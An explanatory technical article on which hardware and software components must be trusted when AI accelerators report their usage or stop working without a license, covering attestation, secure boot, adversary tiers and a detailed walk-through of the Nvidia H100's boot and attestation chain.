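# Trust boundaries in hardware mechanisms for AI compute governance

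## What has to be trusted when a chip reports on or stops its owner

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the specialized processors, called AI chips or accelerators, that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run large models. Under some proposals, the chip itself would count its work and report the total to an outside party, or it would stop working without that party's permission. Both arrangements rely on circuits, code and secret keys, and the company under inspection usually has most of these in its own building.

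Suppose a regulator receives the message "this chip did 300 units of work this month", when the chip did 900. The false report could have many causes. The circuit that counts the work may have missed some of it or reset to zero halfway through the month. The circuit may have counted correctly, but the code that reads it may have recorded the wrong figure. A program on the server may have changed the figure after it left the chip. Someone may have copied the chip's secret key and written the message on another computer. The message may be genuine but a month old, or it may come from a different chip that was idle. Or the regulator's software may accept messages it should reject.

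Accurate reports can mislead too. If a company runs 1,500 equally busy chips but has declared only 1,000, every report can be correct while the company's reported total is a third too low. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns of this kind of selective reporting, of tampering with the meters, and of splitting one job across several data centers.

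### Usage reports and shutdown controls

The demand for usage reports comes from rules that impose duties based on the amount of computation used. The EU AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations until it was revoked in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported figures from developers and had no independent technical means of checking them. A signed count from the chip could provide that check. It could also let rival states verify each other's compliance with a treaty, and *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a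 Washington think tank, argues that it could do so without exposing the developer's code or data.

Shutdown controls address a different worry, that a government loses control of a chip once it leaves the country. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If chips needed a license (here, a signed message that lets a given chip do a limited amount of work), a smuggled chip would slow down or stop when its license ran out. Another aim is to stop AI systems during an emergency, which is what "kill switch" usually means in *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez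 and Ji, 2026). A US bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order such a stop, though for AI models and not for chips, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026).

Both kinds of mechanism remain largely proposals. Ansari puts on-chip metering and enforcement in hardware among the least mature of the 20.

### The parts of an AI server

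An accelerator relies on a host, an ordinary processor in the same server that starts it, sends it jobs and collects the results. Several layers of software sit between a customer's program and the chip. The *operator* is the party that runs the chips and controls the servers around them. It may be an AI developer with its own data center or a cloud company that rents machines to others.

| Part | What it does | Who makes it | Who controls it in use |
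|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | The piece of silicon that performs the arithmetic | A chip designer such as Nvidia; a foundry such as TSMC fabricates it | The designer fixes the circuits; the operator holds the chip |
| On-chip control processors and their firmware | Small processors, with their own low-level code, that start the accelerator and manage its power, memory and security | The chip designer | The designer usually signs the firmware; the operator decides when to install it |
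| Memory | Holds the model and its data while the chip works on them | Memory manufacturers | The operator, through the programs that fill it |
| Network card | Connects the server to other servers | A networking or chip company | The operator |
| Board management controller | A small separate computer that lets staff restart the server and update its firmware from a distance, even when the server is off | The server maker and its suppliers | The operator |
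| Host processor | Runs the operating system and feeds work to the accelerator | A processor company such as Intel or AMD | The operator |
| Hypervisor | Divides one server among several customers | Cloud companies, software firms and open-source projects | The operator |
| Driver | Host software through which the operating system and applications command the accelerator | Mostly the chip designer | The operator, who installs it and may replace it |
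| Scheduler | Decides which job runs on which chips | Cloud companies, software firms and open-source projects | The operator |
| Monitoring agent | A background program that collects readings from the chip and sends them on | The chip designer, the operator or a third party | The operator |

Many firms make these parts, but one party runs nearly all of them. The exception is the die, where the designer keeps firm control because it fixed the circuits before the sale and can make the chip reject firmware that the designer hasn't signed.

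Existing sources of usage data were not designed to resist a hostile operator. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of accelerator), already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter against an adversary, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them. Fleet Intelligence, a higher-level Nvidia tool, helps the company establish the identity and location of its chips. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and Nvidia now requires cloud providers outside the US to deploy it. But the operator deploys the tool on machines it administers itself, so how far a regulator could rely on the readings depends on what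 protects them at lower levels of the system.

No single server has information about the whole cluster either. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a host processor can detect the network connections in its own server but may have no information about the wider cluster, and that a network card has information only about the devices directly connected to it. Accurate reports from 1,000 chips therefore cannot show that the other 500 exist.

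### From a signature to a root of trust

The *verifier* is the party that relies on a chip's report, such as a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner. The *authorizer* is the party whose signature permits a chip to keep working. Most of their tools are standard in computer security.

A *signature* is a value that a device calculates from a message using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the chip signs "300 units" and a program on the server changes this to "200 units", the check fails. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip generates its own key pair, and the verifier receives the public key before any measurement begins. A *nonce* is a number used only once. The regulator sends a new random number with each request and accepts only a report that contains it, so it would reject a copy of last month's report.

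A sound report is then a signed message containing the chip's identity, the period, the count and the nonce. A valid signature shows that someone or something with the chip's private key signed exactly those entries. The recipient can therefore detect a count altered in transit, an old message sent again or a message from the wrong chip. The signature doesn't show that the count is correct, because a meter that misses 600 units and records 300 still produces a report with a valid signature. If the private key has leaked, someone else can also use it to sign a false report.

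So the verifier also needs to know which code read the meter and used the key. A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing one instruction in the chip's firmware changes its hash. In *secure boot*, each stage of start-up runs only if its signature is valid, so a chip with firmware from an unknown author will not start. In *measured boot*, the chip hashes each stage and records the result, so a chip with unfamiliar firmware may start as usual, but its record will show the difference. In the early 2000s, Microsoft, Intel, IBM and others tried to add such features to personal computers, and their trusted computing projects moved from something like secure boot toward measured boot. *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) describes an early version in which a security chip supervised start-up, and a later one in which it only stored a hash of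 the machine's state and withheld decryption keys if the hash was wrong.

*Attestation* is a device's signed statement about its identity and the code it has loaded. The chip signs its record of hashes, and the regulator compares them with the hashes of firmware it has approved. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that a hash distinguishes one program from another but doesn't show whether the program is good. Attestation can establish that a chip runs version 12 of the firmware, but a person has to examine version 12 to find out whether it counts correctly. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so a chip could still load it. *Rollback protection*, a counter that can only rise, stops a chip from going back to version 11.

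Each stage of start-up can check the next, but nothing inside the chip checks the first. The *root of trust* is the component that everyone has to assume behaves correctly, and trust in the other components depends on it. In many chips, it includes a short program that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the silicon to check the first piece of firmware. A *static root of trust* begins its chain of measurements at power-on or reset and covers everything loaded since. A *dynamic root of trust* starts a fresh measurement on a machine that is already running, which is meant to remove the need to trust code that ran earlier.

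### What "trusted" means

Even after all this checking, the truth of the message still depends on some components. The *trusted computing base*, or TCB, consists of every component whose failure or malicious behavior could make the mechanism's guarantee false. For the regulator's message, it includes the meter, the firmware that reads it and the circuit that guards the signing key. The *trust boundary* separates the TCB from everything that may misbehave without breaking the guarantee. The network card can sit outside this boundary because if it garbles the report, the signature check fails and the regulator knows not to accept the figure.

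"Trusted" is used here in the sense of a US Department of Defense definition, quoted by Anderson, in which a trusted component is "one which can break the security policy". Calling a component trusted therefore doesn't imply that it deserves trust. In Anderson's example, a patient trusts a doctor to keep medical records private, meaning that the doctor has the records and could leak them. A stranger who has never seen the records is not trusted in this sense, however honest. The doctor is trusted whether the patient thinks highly of them or they are simply the only one available.

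In this sense, calling a chip's driver "trusted" identifies a weakness in the design, because a bad driver could falsify the count. A designer who wants a reliable mechanism tries to use fewer trusted parts and to choose ones that someone other than the operator has been able to examine.

### The owner as adversary

Ordinary computer security protects a machine for its owner. The attacker is an outsider, and the owner's staff hold the passwords, guard the building and install the updates. With a usage report or a shutdown control, the attacker may be the owner those staff work for. Secure boot, which keeps a thief's code off an owner's laptop, then has to block the owner's code.

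O'Gara and colleagues point out that the users themselves could be the attackers. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, which includes an ordinary company dodging a regulation as well as a hostile state. Other devices already have to resist their owners. Anderson repeats Roger Needham's example of a car's odometer, which has to resist tampering by an owner who is about to sell the car. *Confidential computing*, a set of hardware features that isolate a customer's code and data from whoever runs the host, already treats the operator of a cloud server as a possible attacker, but on behalf of a customer who wants the protection to work. A developer that trains a model in its own data center is both customer and operator, and has no wish for the protection to work when it protects a meter.

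Unlike most outside attackers, the operator also has the chips in hand for years and can practice on spares. CNAS notes that the makers of commercial security features do not typically design them against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The operator may also have a reason to put off security updates. A bank installs an update quickly because the flaw endangers the bank, but an operator that wants to under-report may welcome a flaw in the meter. To address this, CNAS proposes a security module that blocks the chip from operating unless its firmware is up to date.

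Schoen objected to the whole approach. He wrote that threat models that treat the owner as a threat were the exception in the history of computer security, and he wanted a design change, known as owner override, under which the owner's wishes would always prevail. Owners could then produce whatever attestation they chose. There are good arguments for this on a personal computer, but it would defeat the purpose of a usage report, because the regulator would again be relying on a figure that the company had supplied itself.

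Anderson warned that whoever controls the infrastructure of trusted computing gains great power over everyone who depends on it, and this concern does carry over to AI chips. CNAS recalls the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door to private data. An operator that accepts a shutdown control has to trust the authorizer in the Defense Department's sense, because the authorizer can stop the operator's chips by withholding licenses, with or without a good reason.

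## Deriving the trust boundary from the claim and the adversary

Which parts of a chip belong inside its trust boundary depends on what someone is claiming about the chip and on who would gain if the claim were false. James P. Anderson made this point about shared computers in the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), where he wrote that different uses, surroundings and threats lead to different models of a secure system. A designer therefore has to specify the claim and the adversary before deciding which components to trust.

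### The procedure

The first step is to write the claim as a sentence that a measurement could show to be false, such as "The chip holding key K ran at most N clock cycles between 1 March and 31 March." No measurement would settle a claim like "This data center uses its chips responsibly." The claim about the chip specifies a device, a quantity, a limit and a period, and leaving out any of them makes it easier to satisfy dishonestly. Without the period, for example, a report from a quiet week in February would satisfy it.

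The next step is to name the adversary and list what it can reach. For example, the adversary might be "an operator that can replace any software on the host and block any message, but will not open the chip's package". The analyst then asks, for each component, whether the verifier could be wrong if that component gave a false result, failed, or was replaced. If so, the component belongs in the TCB.

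The question covers honest failure because a counter that overflows during a long job makes a report as unreliable as a rigged counter does. It covers replacement because a flawless component doesn't help if something else has taken its place. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a blog essay by a developer who builds signing services of this kind, describes an attacker who swaps a tiny, well-checked signing service for a lookalike. The verifier needs proof of which one is running, however small and sound the original was.

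Once a component is in the TCB, we also have to ask what it depends on. If the firmware that reads the meter is in the TCB, so is whoever can sign new firmware, and so is the computer that holds their signing key.

The last step is to redesign the mechanism so that fewer components are in the trusted computing base (TCB). Suppose the driver reads the count and passes it to the chip for signing. A compromised driver could pass a lower figure, so the driver is in the TCB. If the chip's firmware reads the counter itself, the driver can only delay or drop the report.

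Some redesigns change the verifier's rules without changing the hardware. If a regulator counts a missing report as zero work, the network card can cause the regulator to undercount work by dropping reports, and so can anyone able to unplug a cable. Treating a missing report as a possible violation instead removes both the card and the cable from the TCB.

Analyzing components one at a time can make a mechanism seem safer than it is. Suppose a chip has two meters and the verifier accepts a report only when they agree. An operator could not fool the verifier by altering just one meter, but could by altering both. The analysis therefore has to cover every group of components that one party can alter together.

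### Where the preference for a small TCB comes from

In the early 1970s, the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It feared that a legitimate user would write a program to take control of the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel of specialists, proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

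The panel required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that it run on every attempt, and that it be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. The second volume equates "small enough" with being provably correct. James Anderson reasoned that if the check is suspended for some programs, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Likewise, if a chip's diagnostic mode lets work run unmetered, the code that controls the mode becomes part of the TCB.

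A Honeywell computer of the time, running the GCOS III operating system, failed on all three counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to ask the operating system to handle input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. Test attackers had already broken into it several times. The panel also worried about the tools used to build the software, such as compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine code. It wanted developers to certify that these tools had no backdoors or to check their output independently.

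*Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* recounts that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the preference for small designs its usual name, *economy of mechanism*, in 1975. They observed that ordinary use doesn't reveal security holes, because ordinary users don't try improper ways in. A chip's meter could likewise count correctly through years of normal training and still fail to count one rarely used instruction. Somebody has to find such a flaw by reading the design line by line, which is practical only if the design is short.

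The US Department of Defense then made the trusted computing base a standard for judging products. Schafer's *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, a participant's personal account, describes drafts from May 1982. The August 1983 version had an orange cover, and the standard became known as the Orange Book. To reach its second-highest class, B3, a developer had to put significant engineering effort into simplifying the TCB and removing everything that protection didn't require. The highest class, A1, required the same security features but much stronger evidence that they worked, including a formal model and formal analysis of the design.

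All this work assumed a setting that AI chips usually lack. The reference monitor was designed to stop a malicious user at a terminal, and James Anderson took for granted that locks, guards and procedures would protect the machine itself. In an AI data center, the guards work for the operator, so they don't protect the chip from the operator. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* describes the same change in software. An operating system could keep programs apart because it controlled the layer beneath them, but a cloud customer's program runs on layers that someone else controls. For a chip in the operator's hands, "tamperproof" is therefore by far the hardest of the three requirements, and a small TCB doesn't satisfy it.

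### How strong the evidence for smallness is

The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system core reduced to the few functions that need full privileges. In 2009, researchers in Australia published a machine-checked proof that its C code does exactly what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof took about 11 person-years, or about 20 including the tools and libraries developed for it. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, a proof for 300,000 lines, roughly the scale of GCOS III, would take about 380 person-years, and more if effort grew faster than code size.

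So a complete proof is feasible for a few thousand lines of code and very laborious for a few hundred thousand. But the proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. This is a serious gap for a usage meter, because the hardware is a large part of what the verifier wants to know about.

The 1972 study reports that every known team the government had assigned to break into a computer system had succeeded. James Anderson held that even a failed attack would leave the system's security unknown, since the team might have missed the flaws. If attacks can only show that a system is insecure, confidence has to come from complete analysis, which requires a small system. This is a good argument about what people can check, but neither seL4 nor GCOS III shows how much safer a small system is than a large one built by equally competent people for the same job.

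A shorter TCB is not always better, since five thousand lines of secret code may deserve less confidence than fifty thousand that rival experts have studied. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a *guarantee processor*, a separate, auditable processor that observes an accelerator and checks agreed rules. It notes that auditors may find the same logic harder to verify as firmware on a proprietary chip. Privilege matters too, since ten lines that can write anywhere in memory can change the meter's total.

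The chip designer's interests also matter. It sells to the operators under inspection and answers to its own country's government, so it could have reasons to weaken a meter or hide extra capabilities in it. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne require that a guarantee processor contain no back doors for surveillance or control and no deliberate flaws that would let insiders escape the rules.

A mechanism can also be small because its designer left out the defenses. One proposal for shutdown circuits uses blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, a negligible share of a modern chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be barely enough once designers add protection against voltage disturbances and against attackers who infer a key from power consumption. In smartcards and payment terminals, such protection has required chip area, power and design effort.

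### Why reports and shutdown controls need different properties

A usage report is a claim about the past. It needs integrity, so that the verifier receives the figure the chip recorded, and freshness, so that the figure covers the right period. Signatures and nonces can provide both. The report must also be complete, with no work left out, which is harder to ensure.

Reports can miss work done between them or work done on chips that don't report. A running total that never falls, even when the chip restarts, accounts for work done between reports. If the total was 5,000 units on 1 March and 5,900 on 31 March, the chip did 900 units of work between those dates, even if the reports in between were lost. Detecting unreported chips requires outside information, such as the designer's sales records.

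The operator also runs the network and can block any message, so the verifier must treat a missing report as a finding. It needs a list of the chips that should report, a reporting schedule and a consequence announced in advance, such as assuming that any chip that fails to report worked at full capacity. If each chip can do 1,000 units a month and 20 chips fail to report for a month, the verifier adds 20,000 units to the operator's total. The operator then gains nothing by blocking reports. Chips do break, however, so an honest operator should be able to present failed chips for inspection and have the added units removed.

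A shutdown control supports a claim about the future, such as "this chip will do no work after 31 March unless the authorizer signs a new license". If the chip runs until it receives an "off" signal, the operator can defeat the control by unplugging a cable. Everything between the authorizer and the chip would then be in the TCB. Denial by default avoids this problem because the chip stops unless a valid and current license arrives, so an operator that blocks messages only stops its own chip.

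Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this arrangement for access to files, crediting the idea to Edward Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965 and later chaired the Air Force panel. They preferred it because its mistakes are easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let in someone who should be kept out, and nobody may notice.

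A network failure or a slow authorizer could stop a large AI training run by a company that has followed every rule, which could be expensive. That company has its own claim, "our chips will keep running as long as we comply", and can use the same procedure to find what that claim depends on. Its TCB includes the route by which licenses arrive. The regulator's claim is that chips stop without the authorizer's approval. Its TCB can leave out that route, because a lost license only stops a chip. The authorizer's signing service belongs in both TCBs. If it fails, compliant chips stop, and if someone takes it over, chips can keep running on licenses that the authorizer never approved.

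The two mechanisms can also work together. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an authority could renew a license only after auditors had received evidence of how the operator used the chips. If that evidence kept failing to arrive, the license would lapse and the chips would shut down without anyone sending an "off" signal.

### Who the adversary is and how many chips it must defeat

Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers:

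- **Commercial actors** want to avoid license costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack the logic of the mechanism, by changing firmware where secure boot is weak, disguising their workloads or exploiting a mistake in the license check.
- **Well-resourced non-state actors** in permissive jurisdictions can also attack selected chips physically. With equipment on general sale, they can infer secret keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or upset its voltage so that a check gives the wrong answer.
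- **States** have specialized laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits.

The trusted computing base (TCB) grows with each tier of adversary. If the adversary is a company that won't open the chip package, a designer can treat the wiring inside as safe. If the adversary is a state, the wiring needs its own protection, and the TCB has to include the design tools, the foundry and the packaging plant.

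The number of chips an adversary must alter matters as much as the adversary's skill. O'Gara and colleagues note that developers typically train the most advanced models on very many chips, in some cases more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. If altering one chip in a laboratory takes a technician a full working day, altering 100,000 would take 400 technicians a year of 250 working days, and all of them would have to keep the work secret. A firmware flaw might let the same operator change every chip with one software update. Such a flaw is far more dangerous to a limit on total computation, even if the laboratory attack is more sophisticated.

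Large-scale tampering is also easier to detect. If an operator has altered a fraction f of its chips and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 10,000 altered chips out of 100,000, a sample of 50 gives a 99.5% chance. With only 10 altered chips, the same sample gives a 0.5% chance, but those 10 chips make up 0.01% of the cluster. This formula holds only if tampering leaves a visible trace and inspectors choose from a complete list, so it doesn't cover chips the operator never declared.

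For this reason, many proposals aim to prevent evasion across thousands of chips and accept that an expert might defeat the protections on a single chip. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. A back door inserted during design, packaging or fabrication is a more serious threat, because it would affect an entire production run.

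Sometimes a single chip matters a great deal. If every chip held the same signing key, an attacker who extracted it from one chip could forge reports for all of them, so each chip needs its own key. Enforcing a rule against running a particular dangerous model may also require protection on every chip, because models well below current computation thresholds can pose significant safety risks, according to research cited by Ansari.

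Whether the adversary minds being discovered also matters. A *covert* violator wants others to believe that it is complying, so it may be deterred if tampering leaves marks that an inspector would find. An *overt* violator, such as a state that has withdrawn from a treaty and expelled the inspectors, loses little if they learn that it has opened its chips.

Petrie and Aarne therefore set different standards for verifying past activity and guaranteeing future behavior. Verification requires only that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. To guarantee future behavior, the hardware must also respond to tampering by permanently disabling the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys. Usage reporting is still useful if it ends by revealing that the operator has stopped cooperating, but a shutdown control has to keep working after that point.

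### Three claims about one chip

The table below applies the procedure to a simple design. The operator controls all the host software and the network but doesn't open the chip's package. The chip has its own signing key, and only its firmware can read or reset the cycle counter. The verifier treats a missing report as a finding. "Yes" means the component belongs in the TCB for that claim.

| Component | This chip is genuine | It did at most N cycles | It ran only approved training code |
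|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key and the circuits that guard it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip design, fabrication and key installation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designer's list of genuine chips' public keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up code and firmware that can use the key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verifier's software and its list of approved firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cycle counter, the memory that keeps its total and the firmware that reads it | No | Yes | Yes, if the verifier uses the count to rule out unrecorded work |
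| Circuits that could pause the counter while work continues | No | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Accelerator's memory | No | No | Yes, unless the chip detects changes to the code stored there |
| Host processor, operating system and driver | No | No | Yes |
| Compiler and software libraries | No | No | Yes |
| List of approved training code and the people who reviewed it | No | No | Yes |
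| Network card | No | No | Yes, if it can write to the accelerator's memory |
| Scheduler | No | No | No, if the record shows every job that ran |

The claim that a particular chip is genuine has the shortest list, but a correct signature shows only that some genuine chip answered. An operator with one genuine chip and a rack of fakes could forward every request to the genuine one. To establish that a particular device in the rack is genuine, an inspector has to connect to it directly or tie the signing key to it in some other way.

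The limit on cycles adds to the trust boundary only the meter and the parts that could bypass it or make it miscount. In this design, all of them are inside the chip, where the operator has the least control. The verifier also doesn't need an accurate clock on the chip, because it can request a signed total at the start and end of the period, each with a new nonce.

The claim about training code puts most of the server inside the trust boundary. A training program runs partly on the host processor, which prepares the work and sends it to the accelerator, so a dishonest driver or library could change what the approved program does. Other devices may also be able to change it because, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia lets other companies' hardware directly access its accelerators' memory. The boundary also includes people, because someone has to decide that the approved code is acceptable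 with every setting and dataset it might receive.

The word "only" makes the claim cover the whole period. A report made at start-up would not cover different code that an operator loaded an hour later. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* recommends a fresh attestation for each important operation, and its author's certificate service produces one for every certificate it signs. For a training run, the equivalent might be an attestation for each job and a way to show that no jobs are missing.

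One possible redesign would remove much of the host software from this list. Ansari describes proof-of-training schemes, in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used. The verifier repeats selected stretches of training and checks that they lead from one saved copy to the next. If the host software misreported those stretches, the results wouldn't match. But the verifier then has to trust the computers that repeat the work, and one proposal would use a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Designing secure and efficient protocols for these schemes is still a research problem.

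A successful replay would show that the declared training took place, but it would not rule out other work on the same chips. The cycle counter can help detect that work. If the declared training accounts for 290 units, a reading of 300 means the operator could have done little else, while a reading of 900 leaves about 600 units unexplained.

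## Firmware, driver and attestation on a current AI accelerator

Like the simple chip in the table above, Nvidia's H100 has its own signing key, start-up code that controls which firmware can use the key, and a way to prove what it has loaded. Nvidia developed these parts over several generations of chips and combined them in the H100 for confidential computing, so that a hospital, for example, could process patient records on a cloud company's GPUs without letting the company read them. A regulator would want to use the same parts for a different purpose, and whether they can serve it depends on where Nvidia drew the trust boundary.

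Nvidia has published only part of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They worked on a server with eight H100s, running one in confidential mode. Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs with the operating system's full privileges, so the researchers added code to log its exchanges with the chip. Where the software was closed, they loaded modified libraries around it to record its calls. They couldn't observe the firmware inside the GPU directly, so they inferred what its control processors do from the recorded traffic and from Nvidia's patents and talks. This makes their account of the chip's interior less certain than their account of the driver.

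### Where confidential mode draws the line

A cloud customer usually rents a *virtual machine*, a computer defined in software that has its own operating system and shares a physical server with others. Normally, the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can read everything in them. In a *confidential virtual machine*, the host processor encrypts the machine's memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading it. AMD and Intel make processors that can do this.

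The H100's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU. The Nvidia driver, which runs in the customer's virtual machine, encrypts code and data before they cross memory and wiring that the cloud company controls. The GPU decrypts them on arrival and processes them in a region of its own memory that hardware firewalls prevent the host from accessing. The trusted computing base (TCB) therefore includes the GPU, its firmware and the customer's virtual machine with its driver. It excludes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the board management controller.

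### The boot chain

An H100 starts in stages, and each stage must pass a signature check before it runs. The table follows the order given by Gu and colleagues, who took it from an Nvidia engineer's post on the company's developer forum.

| Component | What it checks | What it holds or does | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| External root of trust, a Microchip CEC1736 controller on some boards | The firmware of the Foundation Security Processor | Anchors the boot chain from outside the GPU | Which guarantees weaken on boards without it |
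| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Its own firmware, then the first program for the GPU System Processor | Starts the GPU System Processor | Whether it also sets up confidential mode and produces attestation reports |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Its main firmware, by means of its first program | Manages the GPU's resources and agrees on encryption keys with the driver | How it hands over to SEC2 inside the chip |
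| SEC2, a security processor | Signed commands and encrypted data from the driver | Reads the chip's permanent private key, signs attestation reports and erases memory | Why it can decrypt data but not encrypt it |

The external controller and a permanent program inside the FSP both check the FSP's firmware. Once the FSP is running, the GSP still needs firmware, and this comes from the host:

1. The driver takes two signed images from its installation package, a first program for the GSP and the GSP's main firmware, and places them in unprotected host memory.
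2. The driver sends the FSP the location of the first program, along with its hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the program and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the first program runs, copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory and checks that too.
5. The GSP starts running its main firmware.

The driver delivers the firmware and triggers its start, but it can't forge an image because it doesn't have Nvidia's signing key. Altering the original in host memory after the FSP has copied it wouldn't change the copy. These protections assume that the chip checks Nvidia's public key against some value fixed in hardware, since an operator could otherwise supply its own key and signature. According to the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the hardware also prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

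An operator with full control of the driver can still refuse to start the GPU or try to load an older image that Nvidia signed, which Nvidia has to block by revoking old versions. The trusted computing base (TCB) for the claim "this chip runs firmware that Nvidia signed" therefore includes Nvidia and anyone else who can use its signing key, but not the driver.

Public accounts differ on which processor performs attestation. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a conference talk from Nvidia and Microsoft, assigned it to the FSP, according to Gu and colleagues, while Nvidia's patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues write that only SEC2 can read the permanent key, but they tie the certificate for that key to the GSP's start-up program. They argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 does not affect security, because both are inside the boundary. A hospital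 can probably accept that, but an auditor who wants to review every program that could sign a false usage report needs to know which processors can use the key.

### Attestation step by step

The H100's attestation process starts at the factory and ends with a comparison on the verifier's computer:

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique private key, the *device identity key*, into fuses on the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nertney writes that Nvidia destroys all other copies of the private key.
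2. At each full reset, the chip combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the *attestation key*. It uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for this new key.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies those for the attestation key and the device identity key. The driver supplies three more, for the authority that provisioned the chip, for the chip model and for Nvidia's root authority.
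4. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, checks that each certificate has a valid signature from the one above it, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked.
5. The verifier sends a nonce of at least 128 bits. The chip returns a report that contains the nonce and is signed with the attestation key.
6. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some component or setting. The verifier compares them with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that version of the driver and firmware. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

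The verifier can safely accept certificates from the driver because step 4 replaces the root certificate with the verifier's own copy. A malicious driver could invent an entire chain, but the root of that chain wouldn't match the verifier's copy. Deriving the attestation key from firmware measurements also helps, because a chip that starts with different firmware should get a different key.

In confidential computing, the verifier often runs inside the customer's virtual machine, and the customer lets programs use the GPU only after the checks succeed. A regulator would run the checks on its own computer but would still depend on Nvidia for the reference values and the revocation list.

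### What the records cover

The measurements describe how the GPU is set up. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud sort them into groups that include settings fixed by fuses during manufacturing, firmware stored on the board, low-level code loaded from the driver package, the state of the firewalls and debugging features after start-up, and settings that can change while the GPU runs. The GPU also signs some information in plain text, such as the driver version, the amount of protected memory and an event log.

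The talk's examples for these groups don't include clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy or hours of use, but it doesn't list all 64 records or specify what goes into the event log. Still, the records are poorly suited to a usage count. They are compared with reference values, and a usage total has none because it differs from chip to chip and from day to day. A count would belong with the plain-text information.

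The attestation report also covers only part of the driver. It includes measurements of the low-level code that the driver package loads onto the GPU's own processors, but only a version number for the driver program that runs on the host processor. The report could therefore look normal even if the driver had been modified, as long as it loaded Nvidia's genuine firmware. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, for example, the GPU still worked in confidential mode with a driver to which they had added logging code.

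A verifier needs a second attestation, from the host processor, to find out which driver is running. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe how Microsoft's Azure cloud combines this attestation with the GPU's. An AMD processor measures the lowest layer of software in the virtual machine, that layer records what starts afterwards, and an agent adds the GPU's measurements to the same record. A remote party can then check the virtual machine and the GPU together. But it has to trust AMD or Intel as well as Nvidia, and Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines.

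### What the host can still read and change

Gu and colleagues also tested how much of the GPU an attacker who controls the host could still access. A GPU's control registers are small storage cells that set its behavior and report its status. Host software normally reaches them through a 16-megabyte range of addresses. The researchers read the whole range once in normal mode and once in confidential mode, four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads per pass.

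In normal mode, 7.94% of the fields (roughly 333,000) returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% (1,042 fields) did, while 99.78% returned zero. Confidential mode hides most of the registers, but Nvidia hasn't published what those 1,042 fields do, and the researchers asked it to explain them. Their scan only read the fields, so it doesn't show which ones the host can change.

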